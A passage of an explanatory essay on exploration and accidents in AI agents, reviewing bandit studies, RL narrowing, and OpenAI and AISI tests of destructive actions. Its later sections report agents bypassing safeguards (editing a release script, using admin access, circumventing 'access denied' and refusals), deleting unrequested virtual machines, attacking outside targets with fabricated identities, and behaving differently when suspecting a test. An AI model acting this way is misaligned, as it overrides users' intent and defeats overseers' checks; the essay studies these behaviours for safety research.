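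People can also do some of the dangerous exploration inside a simulator. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, train a simulator on recordings of past driving and let a person drive in it for a few minutes, including onto the grass and into obstacles. The person then says which short clips are better and whether safety was the reason. The agent uses these judgements to plan its real driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the safety reasons can make its driving significantly safer.

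Training in a simulator supplies the examples of bad behaviour that careful demonstrations leave out. But a simulator trained only on careful driving might predict crashes incorrectly, so it may need data from real crashes.

### Language models as guides for smaller learners

A language model can also act as the prior for a separate agent that learns by trial and error. Xiong and colleagues tested this in text adventure games with PriorZero, which combines a language model of 3 billion parameters with a learner that builds its own model of the game. To choose a move, the learner searches through possible futures. For the first move in the search, it averages the probabilities from its own policy and the language model. After that, the search relies only on what the learner has learned about the game.

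PriorZero, which combines a learner's own policy with a language model's predictions, reached high scores much earlier than the same learner without a language model in two of the four games. In one game, the learner kept walking into and out of a closet. Its own policy still favoured going back in, but the language model gave most of its probability to leaving by the hallway, and combining the two broke the loop. Across 18 grid-world levels the gain was small, with an average final score of 0.82 compared with 0.79.

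With its weights fixed, the language model gave advice that helped at first, but progress then stalled because the moves it favored no longer matched what worked in the game. This happened even in *Detective*, one of the simpler games. Updating the model too early was worse. When Xiong and colleagues trained it from the start, using the learner's still unreliable estimates of which moves were good, performance in the harder game *Zork1* collapsed. The full method lets the learner gain some experience first, then alternates between training the language model and training the learner. So a prior that is wrong about its environment can be corrected, but only with experience in that environment.

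PriorZero reports only reward. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) also reports reward, but its results allow a rough count of accidents. It used FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice and an attempt ends if the agent falls into a hole. The agent was trained beforehand and did not learn during the test. When it was uncertain, it described its surroundings to a language model, which could accept or override the agent's suggested move.

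On new maps of a familiar size, asking for help made little difference and sometimes hurt. On 8-by-8 maps, the agent alone reached the goal in 79% of attempts. With a model of 3 billion parameters, which overrode it more often than any other model did on those maps, it succeeded in 71%. The benefit appeared when an agent trained on 8-by-8 maps had to cross smaller ones. These are the results for 4-by-4 maps:

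| Language model | Attempts that reached the goal | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37% | 6.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0% | 61.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 95% | 7.7 |

Every attempt with the 7-billion-parameter model lasted 61 steps, so the agent presumably wandered until time ran out and never fell into a hole. Nearly all attempts with the 1.5-billion-parameter model were short, so almost all of the 63% that failed must have ended in a hole. The agent without help seems to have fallen into a hole in about half of its attempts and wandered in the rest. The agent earned more reward with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as its guide than with the 7-billion-parameter one, but it had far more accidents, and more than it had with no guide.

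The smallest successful guide sent the agent into holes even though its prompt described each neighbouring square and included an instruction to choose a safe move. These falls were known-hazard mistakes, so they count against premise 2 for small models. The 32-billion-parameter model had the same information and reached the goal nearly every time, so a larger model was much better at using a description of the dangers to choose safe moves, at least on a grid of 16 squares.

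## Experiments on how language models explore

A pretrained model rarely acts as wildly as an agent that starts from random actions. This could be because it is good at picking actions worth trying, or because it hardly explores at all. But an agent that hardly explores will act on initial assumptions it has never checked, so it could still have many accidents of other kinds.

### Choosing between buttons

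The simplest test of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which an agent chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. The agent presses one button per round and sees only that button's result, so it has to try the others to find the best one. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons. One button gave a point 60% of the time, and the other four did so 40% of the time.

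A *greedy* agent, which always presses the button with the best average so far, can get stuck almost immediately. Suppose it starts by pressing each button once. The best button pays nothing with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others pays with probability $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$. The chance of both is

$$0.4 \times 0.87 \approx 0.35.$$

The best button now has an average of 0. The other button's average can shrink but never reach 0 again, so the agent will never go back to the best button.

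GPT-4 with a plain prompt often got stuck too. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it pressed the best button a few times at the start and then never again. Standard bandit algorithms hardly ever did this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of model and prompt, and only one explored well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's average, and an instruction to reason before answering. Some of the others failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often.

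These models are now very old. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why this happens in Google's Gemma 2 models, which are also small and dated. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only about 65% of the buttons, and the one with 2 billion tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. Most of the exploring happened in the first ten rounds.

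The smallest model also tended to repeat its past actions. When its history contained many repeats of one action, it chose that action again 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues point out that small policies trained by behaviour cloning do the same, so the tendency may come from pretraining.

### Knowing and doing

Schmied and colleagues also measured the gap between what a model knows and what it does. They asked the 27-billion-parameter model to follow UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that in its usual form gives each button $a$ the score

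$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average payoff, $n_a$ is how often the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 20 rounds, a button that has averaged 0.6 over ten presses scores about 1.4, while one that has averaged 0.5 over two presses scores about 2.2, so the agent presses the second one.

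The model correctly calculated which button had the highest score in 87% of rounds. Even in those rounds, it chose the best button it had already tried 64% of the time, and the button it had calculated to be best only about a quarter of the time. This counts against premise 2, that pretraining turns human data into a policy and not just into knowledge. A model that fails to act on a calculation it has just done correctly could presumably also fail to act on a warning it has just written.

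The models' results improved a lot when Schmied and colleagues made them try every button once at the start. These models therefore seem to have judged reasonably well once they had the facts, but explored badly. An agent like this makes few random blunders, but it is prone to misreading situations because it forms a belief from one or two observations and doesn't go back to check.

Training can change this. Reinforcement learning on bandit games raised the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points. When its history had few repeats, the trained model copied the most frequent action 35% of the time instead of 70%. Giving it an extra point for each button it hadn't tried before raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. Imitation worked even better. When Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, it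 did about as well as UCB. This supports the 2016 proposal, since it means demonstrations can teach an agent how to explore as well as what to do.

### Finding things on hidden maps

A bandit agent can reach every button at any time. In most real tasks, an agent has to go somewhere or open something before it can learn what is there, and a poor result might come from not looking or from making bad use of what it found. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separated the two. Their agents moved through grids of rooms and mazes containing balls of different values, with instructions to gather information about them. Let $R^*$ be the most that anyone could collect in an episode, $R_{\text{seen}}$ the most that a perfect planner could collect using only what the agent has seen, and $R$ what the agent collected. Then

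$$R^* - R = (R^* - R_{\text{seen}}) + (R_{\text{seen}} - R).$$

The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration, and the second is the loss from not using what the agent knows. For example, if the best possible total is 20, the best total from the balls the agent has seen is 14, and the agent collects 10, then it lost 6 through poor exploration and 4 by not using what it had found.

Most models explored no better than an agent that moved at random. The random agent saw 69% of the rooms on average. GPT-4o saw 54%, because it kept returning to places where it had already found something good. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, saw 88%. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to lose less from poor exploration.

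*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had to find and complete a chain of subtasks on a hidden map. The subtasks had random four-character names, so knowledge from pretraining couldn't help. A move counted as an error only if no sensible strategy would include it, for example going round the same explored loop again. It was an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, and an exploitation error if it already knew where to go. If exploring or using what it already knew would both have been reasonable, the move counted as both kinds of error.

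Models that made more exploration errors succeeded less often. The logarithm of these errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the task's design partly explains this result, because an agent can't finish without finding the pieces. The stronger reasoning models did better, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time. In the second half of a run, Claude tended to head for the goal through familiar places, while Gemini kept passing through new ones.

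Weaker models improved with very little help. A running summary of what GPT-4.1 had already seen raised its success rate from 63% to 93% and cut its rate of exploration errors from 0.30 to 0.05. Giving the subtasks familiar names had mixed effects, which suggests that knowledge from pretraining can guide a search but can also end it too early. In a small test that renamed the subtasks as steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not succeed more often and made about a third more exploration errors, apparently because it acted too quickly on what it already knew.

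Newer models still have trouble searching with images. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests agents that see only part of a canvas at a time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on its record of past images, it stopped after 3.5 moves on average, having seen 58% of the canvas. With a written map of where it had been, it saw 72%. The map also raised the share GPT-5.6-Terra saw from 71% to 81%. On a harder level, however, GPT-5.6-Terra made about 61 moves per attempt even with the map, and 46% of them returned to places it had already been.

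Nothing in these tests can break, so they can't measure accidents. They do suggest that when the best models avoid random trials, the reason is no longer just a failure to explore, at least on small maps described in text. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, also found reasoning models the most promising at using what an agent has already learned. But it is worrying if an agent stops exploring early when it is about to delete something.

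### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base policy?

The experiments above concern exploration within a single attempt. Reinforcement learning explores across many attempts, and researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything its base policy couldn't already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, it has a chance of

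$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

of solving it within $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but drops the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate goes from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 99.4% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this across mathematics, programming and problems with images. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

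| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, so they weren't new to it. A weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) made the narrowing worse. The model did about as well on single attempts as it did without the penalty, but much worse over 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues think the prior is partly responsible for the narrowing, because attempts that stray far from it are mostly nonsense and score zero, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

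One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess some of the answers. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes a reply by Wen and colleagues, who required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer and concluded that reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had done a small check for guessing by hand, and found that the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

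A second reply is that Yue and colleagues tested models on tasks where gains were unlikely to appear. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used controlled tasks and found real gains over 128 attempts, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming tasks fail the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily. Studies reviewed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) suggest that models can also learn to combine skills they already have, though it is less clear whether they can learn entirely new ones.

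The length of training matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper attributes partly to a real improvement in reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that long training, with regular resets of the reference policy in the KL penalty, improved a small model by 55% on logic puzzles and 15% on mathematics.

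These results most plausibly mean that short training on familiar tasks mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and that longer training on less familiar tasks can give it new abilities. Developers have obvious reasons to want those new abilities.

Even the first is only partly reassuring, because the base policy may already be able to take a harmful shortcut that raises the score, and training could make that shortcut the usual method. Combining familiar skills can also create an unfamiliar hazard, since people may have described every step but not what happens when an agent takes the steps in a new order.

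### Paying for novelty

The standard training method compares better attempts at a problem with worse ones, so a model learns nothing when every attempt fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode.

The novelty bonus that Tuyls and colleagues proposed for such cases compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents attempt $i$ inside the model, the reward is

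$$r_i + \beta\, h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus (it isn't the KL weight here), and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight attempts use the same method and the eighth uses a completely different one. The seven share a novelty score of about 1 between them, or 1/7 each, while the eighth gets nearly 1 to itself. It gets this even if its answer is wrong.

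The bonus largely prevented the narrowing. After ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer problems than its base model when both had many attempts. With the bonus, it matched or beat the base model, and on one set of competition problems it solved as many in 80 attempts as the ordinarily trained model did in 256. Its answers were also less probable under the base model, so training had moved it further from that model. A related test used the same measure to pick a varied set of drafts for checking. This nearly always helped strong models, but the weakest gained nothing or got worse. A good prior seems to make deliberate exploration more productive, which gives developers of strong models more reason to use it.

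An agent with access to real files or machines could also earn the bonus by finding new ways to break them, and the further it moves from what people normally do, the less likely anyone is to have written down the dangers. One safer way to widen what a model can do is to train it on a stronger model's solutions, which requires no trial and error by the student. Yue and colleagues found that this extended a model's range where reinforcement learning didn't. But it needs a teacher that already has the skill, and the developer of the most capable model may not have one.

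## Tests of destructive mistakes by software agents

Developers also test agents in environments where, unlike in bandit games and hidden maps, they can destroy things. These agents were pretrained on many warnings about deleting files, so any damage they do is damage that pretraining failed to prevent. OpenAI has published results from such tests for a long series of models behind its coding agent, Codex.

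### Planted work

Requests that sound harmless can lead to dangerous commands. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". (A system card is a developer's report on the safety of a model.) To reset the branch, an agent might run `git reset --hard`, which returns a project to its last saved version and discards every later change. This does no damage if the agent made all the changes itself, but if a user was editing the same files, it deletes their work too.

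In OpenAI's destructive-actions test, the agent does a coding task in a workspace where the testers have deliberately placed a user's changes and data to cause trouble. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is apparently the share of attempts in which those changes and data survive.

| Model | Score for avoiding destruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
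| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 and the higher score for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the last two scores. GPT-5.5 probably has two scores because OpenAI retests the most recent versions of older models.

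These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, where most tasks don't contain a trap. If 1 ordinary task in 100 involved a conflict as awkward as the planted ones, an agent that scores 0.83 would destroy something in about 1 task in 600.

Changes in prompting also make it hard to compare the models. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), when OpenAI introduced that model, it added instructions to the command-line version of Codex so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. Some of the rise to 0.88 may therefore come from the instructions, and some of the later fall from their removal.

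An agent could also get a perfect score for avoiding damage by doing nothing, so OpenAI reports how often a model both preserves the planted work and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on this measure. If the scores are shares of attempts, about half of the attempts that did no damage also failed at the task. OpenAI describes the tasks as challenging, so many of these attempts may have failed because the task was too hard. If an agent left a user's files intact only because it got stuck early, the result is little evidence of good judgement.

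The two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family did worse on both measures. Terra scored 0.81 for avoiding destruction and 0.37 with correctness, and Luna scored 0.73 and 0.32. The largest language model in the frozen-lake experiment was also the best at using a description of the dangers. Both results fit the prediction that mistakes involving known hazards become less common as models learn more from their data.

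### A simulated user who interferes

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning might well encourage this. When an agent trains alone in a sandbox, any unexpected change is probably left over from its own earlier work, so undoing it harms nobody and may make the task easier to finish. The agent therefore never has to learn that a change might be someone else's work.

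OpenAI's solution was to add a second model during reinforcement learning, which played a user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent earned reward if it finished the rollout without reverting those edits. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex this way. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.76, so the simulated user may not fully explain the jump to 0.88, which also coincided with the new instructions.

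Amodei and colleagues called this remedy simulated exploration. The agent presumably overwrote a simulated person's work many times before learning to leave it alone. Pretraining made this practical, because an agent that can't program would never get far enough to have a conflict with anyone. But trial and error was still necessary. GPT-5-Codex had a strong pretrained prior and still failed about a third of the time. Much of the later improvement seems to come from training and instructions aimed at this mistake.

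The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because successive models may also have differed in their pretraining. The scores are also all for finished products, so it's unclear from them whether the pretrained model was never careful enough with other people's files, or was careful enough until reinforcement learning made it less so. The first would count against premise 2, that pretraining turns human data into a sensible policy, and the second would count against premise 4, that training moves the policy only a small distance.

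Agents' written reasoning gives some evidence about which kinds of accident these are. OpenAI had a second model read only an agent's reasoning and try to tell whether the agent had mishandled the planted changes. This was easier with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol was more explicit about its plans to delete, revert or modify files that were there before it started. An agent that writes down such a plan and carries it out has either misread the situation, by treating the files as unimportant, or put finishing the task ahead of preserving them, rather than made a random blunder.

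### Undoing only its own changes

Destructive mistakes are especially common when the task involves deleting things. Suppose an agent has worked on a project for hours while its user, and perhaps other agents, changed the same files. The user then asks it to undo everything it did. To do this safely, the agent has to distinguish its own changes from the others.

OpenAI tested this on long and difficult rollouts:

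| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test and 0.08 on this one. It had learned to work around a user's edits while programming, but this hardly helped when it had to separate those edits from its own. OpenAI then trained its agents on clean-up tasks in which they had to protect simulated user work. GPT-5.5 did much better but still failed to preserve the user's work in roughly four out of ten attempts.

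These results are much what we would expect from the five kinds of accident. An agent can learn about the dangers of undoing changes in a shared project from what people have written, but it has to keep track of who wrote a particular line this morning, or look it up. The results also suggest that training against one destructive mistake may do little to prevent a closely related one, at least in models of that generation.

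### Replaying past work with a new model

To get closer to everyday rates, OpenAI uses *deployment simulation*, which replays past work with a new model. For coding agents, it works like this:

1. OpenAI takes tasks that its own staff gave to Codex, and keeps the record of each up to the agent's final turn.
2. The new model takes that turn instead, which can include a series of commands.
3. Another model stands in for the computer. It has a reconstruction of the code and uses it to produce realistic responses to the commands, so nothing real can break.
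4. A monitor reads the result, including the model's written reasoning, and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size, and in one real case Sol deleted virtual machines that the user hadn't named. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at its highest reasoning settings. The two models had tied on the planted-work test when a pass also required doing the task correctly, so that test alone would have given little warning of the change.

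OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, about 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. A smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, received 36% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar comparison.

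Astra drew about one flag per 1,600 tasks, or roughly 630 per million. Most of the flagged actions may not be accidents in the usual sense. OpenAI describes four of Astra's cases, and none involves deleting anything. In one, the user wanted to release emergency changes from a version of the code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the release script to allow an exception and tried again. In another, Astra was denied access to the normal way of adding test users, so it used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database. In all four cases, Astra purposefully used or granted more access than the user had clearly approved. OpenAI chose the examples, so they may not be typical, but Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

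The method has several limitations. Everything before the final turn comes from the original record, so the test can't show mistakes the new model would have made earlier in the task. The tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, who may supervise agents differently from other people. The simulation is also imperfect. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell real records from Astra's simulated ones, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

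OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a single comparison is less sensitive than that. Neither model received a severity-4 flag in the 54,218 tasks. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-54218\,r}$, which falls below 5% only when $r$ is above 1 in 18,000. The result is therefore compatible with up to 55 such events per million tasks.

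Outside researchers usually can't repeat these measurements because they lack access to private conversations. OpenAI has studied whether these researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That may work for chat, but ordinary conversations rarely include project files that an agent could damage.

### Mistakes in a simulated office

OpenAI also tests agents on office work, using email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous, similar-looking items sit side by side, and the permissions are complicated. Every task has a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the models with and without a *confirmation policy*, a set of written instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. These are the shares of attempts that ended in an unintended outcome:

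| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
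| Service disrupted | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Some rows are higher than the overall rate, so each presumably covers only the tasks that tested for that outcome.

Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in more than a third of the relevant attempts. Adding the policy, a page of instructions, cut this rate by four fifths without changing the model's weights. Sol could evidently identify the actions that needed approval, but often took them without approval unless instructed to get it. Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap in the bandit games, where a model identified the right button and then pressed another. Asking for approval is also a form of the human oversight that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016.

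The policy made much less difference for Astra, because OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions. The absence of destructive actions is encouraging, but in this test even Sol without a policy did far more harm by spending money and sharing information than by deleting files.

Results for the same model also differ widely across the three tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to protect the user's work in about 17% of attempts on the planted-work test, took a destructive action in 2.9% of attempts at office work, and was flagged at severity 3 for any kind of behavior in 0.135% of replayed tasks. The tests measure different things, but most of the gap probably comes from how many opportunities for mistakes the testers deliberately built in.

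OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, also compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a test of difficult office tasks, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 74.7% lower than Fable's, which implies that Fable's rate was a little under half of Sol's. The system card's table gives an improvement over Sol of about 82%, so the announcement and the system card may have used different tasks or versions of the model. The test is weak evidence about which company's models are safer, because OpenAI designed it and trained Astra to behave well in such situations.

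### How far the improvement carries over

Astra's training might have taught it to be careful only in situations like the ones OpenAI tests. To check this, OpenAI built tests after training ended. In one, the agent ran into a barrier it should have respected, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of attempts, and Astra in 19%. In another, a second model had just refused the agent permission to take an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal 5% of the time, and Astra never did.

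Astra's restraint carries over to new tests better than GPT-5.3-Codex's did, though far from completely. OpenAI says it made changes at every stage of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement may come from a better pretrained prior. Either way, developers had to work on restraint deliberately, because a large amount of human text didn't produce it on its own.

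Long-running work gives agents new chances to misread a situation. OpenAI's *dots* are agents that run permanently, each with its own cloud computer, and use GPT-6 Astra. In one test, something changed partway through a task, such as the agent's permissions. The dots handled 45 of 49 cases correctly, including all 17 in which the permissions changed explicitly. The other four were doubtful, and OpenAI says their boundaries were somewhat ambiguous.

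Another test gave a dot a string of related tasks without always announcing when the limits of its authority had changed. The dot had to work them out from business records and earlier decisions. With five tasks between the first and the last, it went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of attempts, for example by editing a shared document it should have left alone. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. If each group of five tasks carried the same risk, we would expect about 16.5%:

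$$1 - (1 - 0.086)^2 \approx 0.165.$$

The agent's mistakes therefore grew at least in proportion to the amount of work. None were severe, and giving the model an explicit reasoning budget reduced them in the longer version. This pattern matches the earlier prediction that an agent should rarely misread a situation when the facts are easy to check, and should do so more often when it has to infer them.

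### When a model recognises a test

An agent might be careful only because it suspects it is being tested. In the deployment simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still drew about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This suggests that the suspicions it wrote down don't explain the improvement, but a model can also act on a suspicion without writing it down.

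Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in just over half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment, where its actions have no real consequences. But if an agent mistakes a real server for a simulated one, any damage it then does is an exploration accident in the second sense.

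The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. The agent had to break into a target after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. Its methods included writing malicious code for other people's open-source projects and inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which it was, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its choices. In some earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before going beyond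 what they were allowed to do.

In one of its own tests, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in the systems surrounding some very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and the institute soon found violations in a different scenario.

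OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring models in training and use, and adversarial audits. Fixed tests seem to predict real behaviour best when they are based on real failures. After problems with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into tests and found that improving on those tests made the model safer in actual use. But tests built this way leave out hazards that nobody has encountered yet.

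## Tests with unfamiliar tools and environments

The agents in OpenAI's tests worked with Git, email and sales software, all of which people have written about at length. Premise 1 of the argument from pretraining is that human data contains plenty of guidance on sensible action. This premise is harder to defend for software that is new or undocumented, or that agents use in ways no person would.

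### Three gaps in human data

Some tools change after a model's training data is collected. Suppose the `--clean` option of a backup program used to delete temporary files, but in the latest version it deletes old backups. A model trained before the change has seen many examples in which the command was harmless, so pretraining makes it more likely to run the command now that it is dangerous. An agent without pretraining would have no such preference. The pretrained agent can easily avoid this mistake if the program's developers documented the change and the agent reads the documentation first.

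Other environments have rules that nobody has written down. For example, the dental practice's appointment program cancels every booking if a certain temporary file disappears. To find this out in advance, the agent would have to ask someone, study the program's code or experiment on a copy.

Agents also work in circumstances that people never face. "Try again if it fails" is good advice for someone making a payment by hand, but an agent could retry 500 times in a minute. Many agents can also be copies of one model. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new form, about ten will misread it, and the others can learn from the first complaint. If 1,000 copies of a model all read the form the same way, there is a 1% chance that they all misread it. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, but the copies could make all 1,000 errors before anyone notices the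 first.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small case of this. Agents played rounds of games, and between rounds they wrote notes and programs that carried over to every later game. Claude Opus 5 became much better at Go on a 5-by-5 board until it made an error building a tool for the last round, and its results dropped sharply.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how agents handle undocumented rules is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 games. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, so both the tool and the environment are unfamiliar. The designers left out words, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid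 similarity to existing games.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without any training. If the median successful player needed $h$ actions for a level and a model needs $a$, the model scores

$$\min\!\left[\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right]$$

for that level. A model that takes 100 actions where people took 10 gets only 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on others.

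When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of four leading models, at 0.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in a 2025 preview scored 12.58% and was an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning rather than a language model. Human data evidently gave models little advantage in these games at the time.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and written records of reasoning from two models that also scored below 1%. Most often, the models identified what a button did but not what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one button rotated a container and another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

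The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. As a result, the models used moves to test ideas from the wrong game. A software agent that made the same mistake might assume that a button in an unfamiliar program does what a similar button does elsewhere.

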